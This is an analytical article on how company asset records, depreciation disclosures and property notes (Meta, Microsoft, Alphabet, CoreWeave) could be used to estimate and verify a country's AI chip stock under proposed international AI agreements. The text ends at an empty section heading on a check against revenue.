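# Company asset records and financial filings as evidence of a country's AI chip stock

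## What would have to be reconstructed, and from which records

Company asset records are the accounts, registers and loan documents in which a business tracks the equipment it owns. Companies produce them for investors, tax authorities and lenders, but they may also be useful in arms control. Training the most advanced AI systems takes thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, and several research groups have proposed international agreements that would restrict these chips or what countries may do with them. Under such an agreement, each government would declare how many chips are within its borders, and the other governments would want a way to check the number. An examiner could try to work out a count from the records of companies that have spent billions of dollars on chips.

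### Why an agreement starts with a declaration

If a treaty requires every large group of chips to stay in a monitored building, the parties need to know what chips exist on the day it takes effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two older arms treaties that began with this kind of information. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty provided inventories of their capital ships with the tonnage of each. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged classified data on the location of their declared strategic arms.

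Nuclear safeguards are the closer model because they cover a material that has civilian uses and is held by private firms. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares accounting for uranium with accounting for high-end chips. Nearly all states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and these states must declare the amount and location of all nuclear material in their territory. International inspectors then check those accounts regularly, as Baker describes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar process for chips, which would first be located, for instance through self-reports and physical inspections, and then monitored. Any control that relies on the first declaration would therefore miss chips left out of it.

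The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight, and the same is true of governments reporting on their own chips. External oversight has to check both that every listed asset is real, which auditors call existence, and that every real asset is listed, which they call completeness. The two checks differ greatly in difficulty.

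An inspector can test whether the listed chips exist by picking serial numbers at random from the list and asking the operator to produce the chips. Suppose a government lists one million accelerators and 10,000 of them are not at their listed locations. Each random check then has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a false entry. Under the sampling formula Baker gives, 230 checks are enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

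If the 10,000 chips are real but the government left them off the list, the same 230 checks will find none of them, and neither will 230,000, because a sample drawn from a list can only contain what is on it. The inspector has to search places instead. For a declared data center, Baker suggests counting the chips in every server room, examining rooms that supposedly hold none, looking for secret rooms, and watching the exits so that nobody moves hardware between rooms. Those steps cover only buildings the government has named. For everywhere else, he relies on satellites, tracking purchases of data-center equipment, and short-notice inspections of suspected sites.

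The International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards relied heavily on mechanical inspections of individual facilities. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), this contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began judging each state on a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities. Company records could form part of a similarly broad range of information about a country's AI chips.

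### The terms

An *accelerator*, or AI chip, is a processor built for training AI models and for inference, which means running a finished model. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. They differ widely in speed, so the number of accelerators in a country is a poor measure of what it could do with them. A mixed stock can instead be measured in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so an accelerator with twice that rate counts as two.

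A *holder* is an organisation that owns or possesses accelerators, whether or not it uses them. A cloud company that rents time on its machines is a holder, but its customers are not. If one firm leases its machines to another firm that runs them, both are holders, and an examiner who adds up both sets of books will count the same accelerators twice.

*Capital expenditure* (capex) is the money a company spends in a period on assets that it will use for several years. It includes land and buildings as well as accelerators. *Depreciation* spreads the cost of an asset over the years of expected use. A company that buys a server for $300,000 and expects to use it for six years will usually book a cost of $50,000 a year. After two years the server has a book value of $200,000, although it still contains the same number of accelerators. Anyone estimating chip counts from book values therefore has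 to add the depreciation back.

The *fixed-asset register* is a company's internal list of its long-lived assets, with the cost, date and location of each and often a serial number. *Collateral* is property that a borrower pledges to a lender, who may seize it if the borrower stops paying. A lender that accepts accelerators as collateral and a treaty inspector both want to know what the accelerators are and where they are.

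### Four kinds of record

| Record | Who makes it | Who can see it | Money or units | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published accounts | The company; an outside auditor gives an opinion on them | Anyone, if the company's shares trade publicly or the law requires publication | Money | Country or region at best |
| Depreciation disclosures | The company, in the notes to its accounts | Anyone who can see the accounts | Money and years | No |
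| Loan and collateral filings | The lender files the public notice; lender and borrower draw up the contract | Anyone for the notice, in countries with a public register; often only the parties for the contract | Mostly money; some documents describe or list the equipment | Sometimes |
| Internal registers | The company's own finance and data-center staff | The company and its auditor; an inspector only with a right of access | Both | Usually, down to the site |

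The easier a record is for outsiders to obtain, the less detail it contains. Anyone can read a listed company's annual accounts, but they list almost nothing that an inspector could physically count. The company's internal asset register comes closest to what an inspector needs, but outsiders cannot see it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each government to submit a register of its larger chip clusters, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the network connections between them. A well-kept fixed-asset register could supply most of this, but engineers would have to add the network connections. A company also takes scrapped servers off its books, whereas the draft treats broken and decommissioned chips as working until an international body has certified their destruction. An honest company's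 register could therefore show fewer chips than its government declares, and an examiner should allow for this before treating the difference as a warning sign.

Governments do not generally hold such lists today, and that includes the United States, which regulates most exports of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, has the quantities and buyers named in licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these documents record cumulative shipments rather than the chips now in a building, and that the bureau's general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs. The exception is Data Center Validated End Users, foreign data centers with a special standing authorisation to receive controlled chips, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. This is a useful precedent because it shows that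 a government can make access to chips conditional on a current list of them.

### What the verification proposals say about financial records

Research on verifying AI agreements often mentions financial monitoring, but only briefly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence as one of ten methods, along with satellite imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring and several kinds of inspection. Governments would track suspicious transactions involving the components of AI development. Banks could be required to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, and officials would compare the results with customs data. The proposal is modeled on the American system of suspicious activity reports, in which banks alert the Treasury's financial crimes unit to possible money laundering.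 Wasil and colleagues also note that buyers could evade this monitoring by using shell companies.

This would catch payments as they happen, but a declaration covers a stock of chips that holders have built up over years, much of it through ordinary purchases that no bank would have had reason to flag.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would come closer to recording a country's chip stock. It covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or with more memory than 16 H100s have together. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the threshold, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each government would have to locate and inventory all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would then update its register at least every 90 days.

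The deadline looks optimistic given the draft's own estimates. In the timeline projected in an appendix on locating chips, governments register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters near the threshold of 16 in the second year.

To find the chips, governments could use "sales records and other financial information from chip distributors", along with compulsory reporting, interviews and police work. Under the approach in the appendix, authorities would collect the previous few years' sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, from distributors, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They would then compare the buyers with the declared clusters. International inspectors could just spot-check samples of the sales data. Scher and colleagues rate this tracking as very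 useful to a domestic authority for clusters of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, and only somewhat useful for smaller ones. For international verification, they rate it as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, because they argue that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

Sales records do speak to completeness, and this is their great merit. The seller's list exists whether or not the buyer wants to declare anything. But a sale is an arrival, and the declaration is about what remains:

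chips held today = chips held at the start + chips received since − chips sold, moved away or destroyed since

A manufacturer's records show which chips the first buyer received, but they contain little about whether that buyer later resold them, shipped them to another country or threw them out. Smuggling widens this gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and the manufacturer's ledger lists the wrong holder for those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and several co-authors, suggests following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, which would cover departures as well as arrivals. The buyer's own books, if honest, also cover departures, because a company has to account for an asset when it sells or scraps it.

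Avellar and Grunewald describe two uses for company documents. Exporters would search corporate filings for a buyer's hidden links to banned organisations, which helps to establish who the buyer is but not how many chips it has. Before an inspection, the company would hand over an inventory list with serial numbers for the inspectors to check on site. They warn that companies can forge export documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures, and that checking such documents alone would probably work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. A government that wants to conceal chips from a treaty partner is unlikely to be that unsophisticated.

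*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements by purpose. Fifteen types of policy are meant to keep declared facilities compliant, eleven to bring new chips under control, and eight to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals pay less attention to hidden capacity than to monitoring what is already inside the system. Only two of the proposals, those of Wasil and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart, include financial intelligence, which Koopmanschap and Barten classify as a way to bring new chips under control. Their own analysis of hidden capacity, however, includes sales records and company documents among the useful sources, and it cites work that has already traced roughly three quarters of the world's AI chips to an owner. They do not urge researchers to concentrate on detection,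 since progress there may be harder to achieve.

None of this work explains how to audit a company's books. The entry on financial intelligence by Wasil and colleagues covers only payments, the appendix by Scher and colleagues relies on the seller's records, and the taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten lists company documents but gives no procedure for reading them. It is still an open question how an examiner would estimate the number of accelerators from a company's capital expenditure, or check its fixed-asset register for missing entries.

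The omission matters most for medium-sized clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. Verification between the draft treaty's threshold of 16 and the satellite limit of 10,000 therefore depends largely on documents and on people willing to talk. At the 2025 price of an H100, the hardware for one cluster in that range costs between $500,000 and about $310 million. The lower figure could be lost to rounding in the accounts of any company that reports in millions of dollars, and even the higher one is small compared with the tens of billions that the largest holders spend in a year.

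## From capital spending to a chip count: reading published accounts

An examiner can estimate a company's accelerator count from its published accounts in five steps: find the servers in the property note, work out how much the company added during the year, estimate what share of that went on accelerators, divide that amount by the cost of one installed accelerator, and state the result as a range. The accounts provide figures for only the first two steps. The share and the cost have to come from other sources, and the estimate depends mostly on them.

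### The property note and its roll-forward

The property note is the table in a company's accounts that splits its property and equipment into classes such as land, buildings and servers. Meta's is one of the clearest. The figures below are from edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026), a copy of the table in Meta's annual filing.

| Meta, $ billion at 31 December | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
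|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network assets | 68.4 | 98.0 | +29.6 |
| Buildings | 47.1 | 55.6 | +8.5 |
| Construction in progress | 26.8 | 50.5 | +23.7 |
| Finance lease assets | 5.4 | 8.2 | +2.8 |
| Land, leasehold improvements, other equipment | 17.0 | 21.4 | +4.4 |
| Total gross cost | 164.7 | 233.7 | +69.1 |
| Accumulated depreciation | −43.3 | −57.3 | −14.0 |
| Net book value | 121.3 | 176.4 | +55.1 |

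Gross cost is the right column to use because it stays the same from when a server enters service until the company retires it. Meta's note has no net figure for servers alone anyway, because the company deducts depreciation only from the total.

The gross cost of any class of asset follows a simple identity, which accountants call a roll-forward:

closing gross cost = opening gross cost + additions − retirements

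The accounts give the opening and closing figures. Additions equal the change between them plus retirements, which companies seldom publish by class.

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who owns it, applied the identity to Microsoft for the second half of 2025. The gross cost of Microsoft's property and equipment grew by $68 billion. Epoch AI counted about $65 billion of capital expenditure in those six months, and Microsoft's unpaid bills for equipment grew by $16 billion. Additions were therefore about $81 billion, so retirements must have been about $13 billion.

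IT equipment contributed 57 per cent of the growth, or about $39 billion. Epoch AI believes that most of the retired assets were servers and network equipment, but Microsoft's filings do not confirm this. If all $13 billion of retired assets were IT equipment, Microsoft bought about $52 billion of it, a third more than the growth in that class.

Retirements also make growth in a company's server line a poor upper limit on what it spent on accelerators. Most servers that companies scrapped in 2025 dated from before the AI boom, and few contained accelerators. Suppose a company retires $10 billion of ordinary servers and buys $10 billion of AI servers in the same year. Its server line does not change, but the company has gained 200,000 accelerators if each one costs $50,000 to install.

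It is still a better starting point than capital expenditure, which also includes buildings and often follows the date of payment rather than delivery. The difference can be large. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, reports $26.7 billion in unpaid purchases of property and equipment, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Microsoft therefore received almost $20 billion more equipment than it paid for that year. The same report attributes a $22.2 billion increase in "other investing" mainly to arrangements for buying components. Microsoft lists this separately from additions to property and equipment, so an examiner would have to find out what the components were and who held them.

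### A worked estimate for Meta

Meta's servers and network assets rose by $29.6 billion in 2025. The number of accelerators behind that rise is:

accelerators added = rise in server line × accelerator share ÷ installed cost per accelerator

Installed cost means the price of the accelerator plus its share of the cost of the server, the rack and the network that connects it to other accelerators. This example assumes that each accelerator had an installed cost of $40,000 to $50,000 and that accelerators, at that cost, made up 50 to 90 per cent of the rise. Both ranges are illustrative, since Meta publishes neither figure.

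| Share of the rise | At $50,000 each | At $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% ($14.8 billion) | 300,000 | 370,000 |
| 70% ($20.8 billion) | 420,000 | 520,000 |
| 90% ($26.7 billion) | 530,000 | 670,000 |

The range of 300,000 to 670,000 chips comes mostly from uncertainty about the share of server spending that goes to AI. With the cost per chip fixed at $45,000, raising that share from 50 to 90 per cent raises the count from about 330,000 to 590,000. Varying the cost across its full range, with the share fixed at 70 per cent, only moves the count between 420,000 and 520,000. The most useful question an examiner could ask Meta is therefore how much of its server spending goes to AI.

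The cost assumption has reasonable support. In its methodology for estimating chip ownership, Epoch AI puts racks of Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, at under $50,000 per GPU, including networking. It also cites a 2024 report that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or about $37,500 each. Press figures can be much less accurate. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for a site in Abilene, Texas, or $100,000 each. Epoch AI considers the spending and chip figures inconsistent and suspects that the $40 billion covers a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Assuming a price of $100,000 per GPU would halve every chip count.

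Sales estimates provide a check on the share. Epoch AI attributes 11 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Meta in one estimate and 13 per cent in another, and its other numbers imply that this revenue was about $200 billion. Meta would then have bought $22 billion to $26 billion of Nvidia equipment, equal to 74 to 88 per cent of the growth in its server line.

This suggests a share in the upper half of the 50–90 per cent range, but the comparison is rough. Some of the Nvidia equipment was probably still in transit or recorded as construction in progress at the end of the year, which would make the true share lower. The share could also be higher, because Nvidia purchases leave out Meta's spending on other accelerators. Meta is one of AMD's two largest customers for AI chips and has deployed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design.

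The estimate also leaves out some chips that a government would have to declare and an inspector would count, such as those still in crates. Meta's construction in progress rose by $23.7 billion, and the company does not disclose how much of that is unfinished buildings and how much is servers waiting for power. Every $1 billion of AI servers represents 20,000 to 25,000 accelerators. If AI servers made up a quarter of the rise, Meta had roughly 120,000 to 150,000 more accelerators than the server line shows.

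Accounting for retirements would raise the estimate by less. Meta's total gross cost grew by $69.1 billion, and Epoch AI gives its capital expenditure for the year as $72 billion. If nothing else affected the total, Meta retired about $3 billion of assets. Adding that amount back to the server line would raise the chip count by 30,000 to 70,000. Retirements could have been larger if the gross cost also included purchases Meta had not yet paid for, as happened at Microsoft.

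The result so far gives the number of accelerators but not their type. Epoch AI's estimate for the Abilene site treats one Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If the 300,000 chips at the bottom of the range were all H100s, they would equal 300,000 H100-equivalents, while 670,000 Blackwells at the top would equal about 1.7 million. For an agreement that sets its limits in computing power, the top of the range would therefore be more than five times the bottom, instead of a little over twice, and the accounts contain nothing that would narrow the range.

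An examiner needs a starting stock to turn one year's additions into a total. Meta provided one in January 2024, when it said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) that year and to end the year with computing power equal to 600,000 of them. Adding the 2025 range to that 600,000 gives 0.9 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. However, Meta never confirmed that it met its plan, and the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought only 224,000 Hoppers in 2024.

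Judging by Epoch AI's figures, even the top of this range may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, between a seventh and a quarter of the Nvidia computing power owned by each of the four largest buyers, including Meta. Meta would then have held at least 2.2 million H100-equivalents in Nvidia chips alone. The items missing from the simple calculation could explain much of the difference, since accounting for servers not yet placed in service and for retirements would raise the count. Epoch AI's number is also an estimate, but an examiner who relied only on the server line would probably have accepted a declaration that was far too small.

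The accounts also go out of date quickly. Meta filed its figures for December 2025 within a month, but its spending has grown since. Martin (2026), in *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, reported that Meta had raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast to $135 billion, nearly twice what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI notes that, among the largest cloud and data-center companies, only Meta and Microsoft publish a breakdown of their property every quarter. For the others, an examiner may have to use a table that is almost a year old.

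### How the other large companies differ

An examiner who moves from Meta to Alphabet or Microsoft finds a different table each time.

| Company and period | Closest line in the property note | Opening, $bn | Closing, $bn | Rise, $bn | What else is in the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Servers and network assets | 68.4 | 98.0 | 29.6 | Ordinary servers, network equipment |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Technical infrastructure | 141.9 | 203.7 | 61.8 | The same, plus data-center land and buildings |
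| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | Servers, network equipment and software | 132.8 | 215.9 | 83.0 | Ordinary servers, network equipment, internal software |

Alphabet's note, in the copy published by edgar.tools (2026), says only that servers and network equipment made up approximately 60 per cent of technical infrastructure at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Sixty per cent of the rise in technical infrastructure is $37 billion, but this estimate is sensitive to rounding because it is the difference between two large approximate numbers. If the true share was anywhere from 57.5 to 62.5 per cent on each date, servers and network equipment grew by between $28 billion and $46 billion. Alphabet's assets not yet in service grew by a further $28 billion, which the note does not break down.

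Google's own chips are a larger problem for the method. A company records a chip at the price it paid, and Google pays far less for a TPU than Nvidia's customers pay for a GPU. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs from Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, and received roughly two million. That is about $6,000 to $6,500 per chip, not counting servers, networks and buildings.

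Epoch AI thinks the total cost of Google's TPU data centers was probably several times the cost of the chips. If it was three times the chip cost, each TPU cost less than $20,000 to install. Dividing the same spending by $45,000, a cost per chip that suits Nvidia equipment, would give about 830,000 chips instead of two million. An examiner therefore has to split Google's spending between TPUs and Nvidia GPUs before dividing by a cost per chip, and Alphabet's property note does not help with this.

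Amazon has the highest capital expenditure of the group, but Epoch AI notes that a large minority of it goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Amazon also designs its own accelerators, called Trainium. Epoch AI considers Amazon's and Google's capital spending less informative than that of Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

Oracle is at the other extreme. It leases its data centers and has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure goes on equipment. It spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, around half of what Meta spent in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes that it bought more than half as many Nvidia chips as Meta. Accelerators make up a larger share of reported spending at Oracle than at Amazon, so applying a single ratio to every company would give the wrong chip count for both.

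Microsoft also tells investors what share of its capital expenditure goes on short-lived assets, which it described as primarily CPUs and GPUs. On the earnings call for the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) put this share at roughly two-thirds of $41 billion, or about $27 billion. The $27 billion cannot all have been spent on accelerators, because CPUs are the general-purpose processors found in every server and Microsoft said that customers were using AI and non-AI infrastructure together.

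The proportion also changes over time. In the quarter to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), only about half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion in capital spending went on CPUs, GPUs and replacements for old server and network equipment. An examiner who assumed the proportion was still half in June 2026 would have estimated $20.5 billion of short-lived assets instead of $27 billion.

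Rising prices are another source of error in 2026. Microsoft said its spending for the June quarter included the effect of higher component prices. If the installed cost of an accelerator rises by 20 per cent, from $45,000 to $54,000, and the examiner keeps using the old figure, every estimate will be 20 per cent too high and an honest declaration will appear to omit a sixth of the chips. The examiner therefore needs to update installed costs at least as often as companies publish their accounts.

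None of these property notes shows where the servers are, which is what a national declaration is about. Microsoft separately reports the location of its long-lived assets, with $300.4 billion in the United States and $175.2 billion elsewhere at June 2026. It names only countries with more than 10 per cent of the total, so it combines all countries outside the United States into one figure. The totals also include assets such as goodwill from past acquisitions. Microsoft classifies the assets by the location of the company that controls them, so a server in one country that belongs to a subsidiary in another would appear under the subsidiary's country.

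### Leases and Microsoft's change of July 2026

US accounting rules divide leases into finance leases, which resemble a purchase, and operating leases, which resemble renting. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's remaining economic life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75 per cent. A 15-year lease on a building expected to last 15 years is a finance lease. If the company instead expects the building to last 25 years, the lease covers only 60 per cent of its life and may be an operating lease, depending on the other tests.

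On Microsoft's earnings call of 29 July 2026, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that the company was extending the useful lives of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, starting with the new financial year. Its 10-K for the year to June lists useful lives of five to 15 years for buildings. The 10-K includes finance leases in property and equipment and reports operating leases on a separate line. With the longer useful lives, more of Microsoft's future data-center leases would be operating leases, which the company leaves out of its reported capital expenditure.

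Hood lowered the forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion. The company had put it at roughly $190 billion in April, according to BTW Media. She said that apart from the accounting effect, Microsoft's investment plans for the year had not changed. Fortune (2026) also reported that actual spending would stay the same. But the lower number was easy to misread. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) opened with a forecast below Wall Street's estimates, although it also explained why.

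If an examiner mistook the $15 billion for a real cut and assumed that half of it would have gone on accelerators, they would remove 150,000 to 190,000 chips from the estimate for Microsoft, even though all of those chips were still on their way. Using the server line in the property note avoids this mistake, because the leases are for data centers and would have appeared under buildings.

The change also affects the share of short-lived assets. In the June quarter, Microsoft's $41 billion included $5.6 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data-center sites. Without those leases, the same $27 billion of short-lived assets would have been 77 per cent of the total instead of two-thirds. For the September quarter, The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reported a share of around three-quarters. The reclassification alone could have produced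 most or all of that increase, although Microsoft may well have bought more servers that quarter.

The forecast fell again in October, to $170 billion. Capital expenditure for the September quarter was $45.2 billion, below the $50 billion Microsoft had expected. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Jonathan Neilson, the company's head of investor relations, attributed the shortfall to other companies delivering capacity late. Microsoft's forecast had dropped by $20 billion in six months, apparently without the company deciding to buy fewer chips.

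Leases of data-center buildings affect only the money totals, but a finance lease on servers can lead to double counting. Under a finance lease, Microsoft would record another company's servers in its property and equipment as though it had bought them, while the owner may still list them. Under an operating lease, the servers don't appear in Microsoft's property note, so the examiner has to find them in the owner's.

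Many companies also rent computing power as a service, without leasing any particular machine. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its accounts for March 2026, lists $237.7 billion of non-cancelable contracts, mostly for cloud capacity from other companies and for servers, network equipment and data centers. It lists another $182.9 billion of leases that have not started, for data centers and some network infrastructure. The rented cloud capacity will never appear in Meta's server line, so the examiner also needs the cloud providers' accounts.

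The Abilene site shows how one data center can appear in several companies' accounts. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all of the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it. The accelerators should therefore be in Oracle's property note. OpenAI's accounts would show a large expense for cloud services, and the site owners' accounts would include the building but not the servers in it.

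### How Epoch AI uses capital expenditure

Epoch AI has gone further than anyone else with public figures for chip ownership. It starts from Nvidia's revenue, rather than the buyers' accounts, and divides it among the customers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-center revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated how much each of them buys, and Epoch AI averages those estimates, attributing about 21 per cent of the revenue in 2024 to Microsoft and about 11 per cent to Meta.

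It then converts revenue into a number of chips, correcting for discounts. If the largest buyers account for a share *h* of sales and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If they make up half of sales and get a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, the multiplier is about 1.03 to 1.06. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty over how much each company bought.

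Epoch AI used capital expenditure to test those shares. It multiplied each company's assumed share by Nvidia's revenue and compared the result with the company's reported capital expenditure. For both Microsoft and Meta, the implied spending on Nvidia grew quickly through 2023 and reached about 30 per cent of total capital expenditure in 2024.

When the test was applied to 2025, keeping Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at 11 per cent implied that the proportion of Meta's capital expenditure going to Nvidia had fallen, even though its total spending was rising fast, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. It kept Microsoft's share at 21 per cent because the resulting figures looked plausible. With Nvidia's data-center revenue at about $200 billion, these shares mean that Meta spent roughly 36 per cent of its $72 billion capital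 expenditure on Nvidia equipment, and Microsoft roughly 38 per cent of its $110 billion.

Epoch AI also sketched a way to calculate Nvidia purchases directly from capital expenditure, which is close to what a treaty examiner would want. The calculation gave about 11 per cent for Meta and 18 per cent for Microsoft. Epoch AI says these results are consistent with the analysts' estimates and leaves a full model for future work.

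The two sets of figures agree only broadly. Those for Meta differ by two percentage points of Nvidia's 2025 revenue, which is about $4 billion, or 80,000 to 100,000 accelerators at the installed costs used above. The three-point difference for Microsoft is equivalent to 120,000 to 150,000 accelerators. The sketch also gives Meta the 11 per cent share that Epoch AI had rejected because of Meta's capital expenditure. Used to check a declaration, the comparison would probably reveal that a company had left out half of its accelerators, but it might not reveal an omission of 15 per cent.

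## Testing the method on a company that publishes its chip count

The simplest way to check the money-to-chips calculation would be to run it on a company that has published its chip count. The best candidate is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, mainly to AI developers. When it went public in March 2025, it published the number of GPUs it was running and the power of its data centers, along with audited accounts. Nearly all of its equipment is for AI, so the examiner doesn't have to guess how much of the spending went on accelerators, which was the largest source of uncertainty for Meta. This makes the test an easy one that mostly checks the assumed cost per chip.

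### What CoreWeave disclosed

CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, dated 27 March 2025, gives figures for three year-ends.

| 31 December | Data centers | GPUs running | Active power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | More than 17,000 | About 10 MW |
| 2023 | 10 | More than 53,000 | More than 70 MW |
| 2024 | 32 | More than 250,000 | More than 360 MW |

The GPU counts are all lower limits, and they leave out chips that CoreWeave had received but not yet switched on. Active power is the power that the data centers already receive. CoreWeave had contracts for about 1.3 GW at the end of 2024, and an examiner who mistakenly used that number instead of active power would conclude that the company had almost 900,000 GPUs.

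Some GPUs would also not count as accelerators under a treaty. The 2022 fleet averaged only 588 watts per GPU, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes as a sign that the fleet included graphics cards and other low-power chips. By the end of 2024, most of its GPUs were Hoppers, such as the H100 and H200.

Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, but according to the notes to CoreWeave's accounts, customers do not take possession of the hardware, so CoreWeave holds it.

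The 32 data centers averaged about 7,800 GPUs and 11 MW each. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites may miss sites smaller than 10 MW. The average is close to that threshold, and some of the 32 were presumably smaller than average, so a published company total can include chips that a satellite search would miss.

### Power per chip

Epoch AI uses CoreWeave's growth in 2024 to work out how much power each new chip required:

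(360 MW − 70 MW) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) = 290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 W per GPU

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so slightly less than half of this power is for the GPU itself, and the rest runs the other parts of the server and the network. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired no GPUs from 2023 and that nearly all the GPUs it added were H100s or H200s. Both assumptions are plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Hoppers made up 95 per cent of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024.

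The disclosures are too imprecise to justify all four digits. If CoreWeave rounded its power down to the nearest 10 MW, the 2023 GPU count down to the nearest thousand and the 2024 count down to the nearest ten thousand, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1,350 to 1,530 watts.

A second calculation gives nearly the same number. Epoch AI puts the power of an H100 server at 1,275 watts per GPU and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,454 watts. The close match also supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave reports only the power available to computers, excluding cooling. If cooling took 20 per cent of the 290 MW, only 1,178 watts would remain for each GPU, less than the 1,275 watts that the server alone is rated to use.

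### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

During 2025, CoreWeave reported its power capacity every quarter but not its GPU count. Capacity rose from 360 MW to 420, 470, 590 and then 850 MW, an increase of 490 MW. That would be enough for 333,000 more GPUs at 1,472 watts each. But CoreWeave had started to install Blackwells, which use more power, so Epoch AI estimated a separate figure for each type.

| Chip | Rated power of the chip | Estimated power including other computing equipment |
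|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 700 W | 1,472 W |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 1,200 W | 2,080 W |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | 1,400 W | 2,258 W |

Epoch AI then assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers, excluding the versions made for China. It used that mix to divide each quarter's new power among the chip types.

Because Nvidia's sales mix shifted during the year, the result depends on how long CoreWeave took to install what it bought. Epoch AI assumed a lag of one quarter in the first half of 2025, in line with the three months that CoreWeave's presentations showed between buying GPUs and earning revenue from them. It shortened the lag to 0.8 quarters for the third quarter and 0.4 quarters, or about five weeks, for the fourth. By then, a one-quarter lag would have left billions of dollars of equipment idle. CoreWeave's managers also said they had deployed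 more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the data-center space.

The model estimates that the company added about 247,000 GPUs in 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 237,000 to 258,000. That brings its deployed fleet to about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100-equivalents. The new chips average a little over two H100-equivalents each.

The interval looks too narrow. Epoch AI's simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the installation lag and the power used by Blackwells, but in every run CoreWeave buys the same mix of chips as the market. If all 490 MW had gone to B300s, CoreWeave would have added 217,000 GPUs, compared with 333,000 if it had all gone to Hoppers. The actual number is almost certainly between the two, but CoreWeave may well have bought a larger share of Blackwells than the average customer, since it was the first cloud company to make racks of GB200s generally available.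 In that case Epoch AI's chip count is too high and its estimate of computing power is too low, because a Blackwell does more computing per watt.

CoreWeave may also have had power available before it installed the chips. It added 260 MW in the fourth quarter, enough for around 120,000 Blackwells. If 25% of that capacity still had no chips installed on 31 December, the estimate is about 30,000 GPUs too high.

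#### The check against revenue

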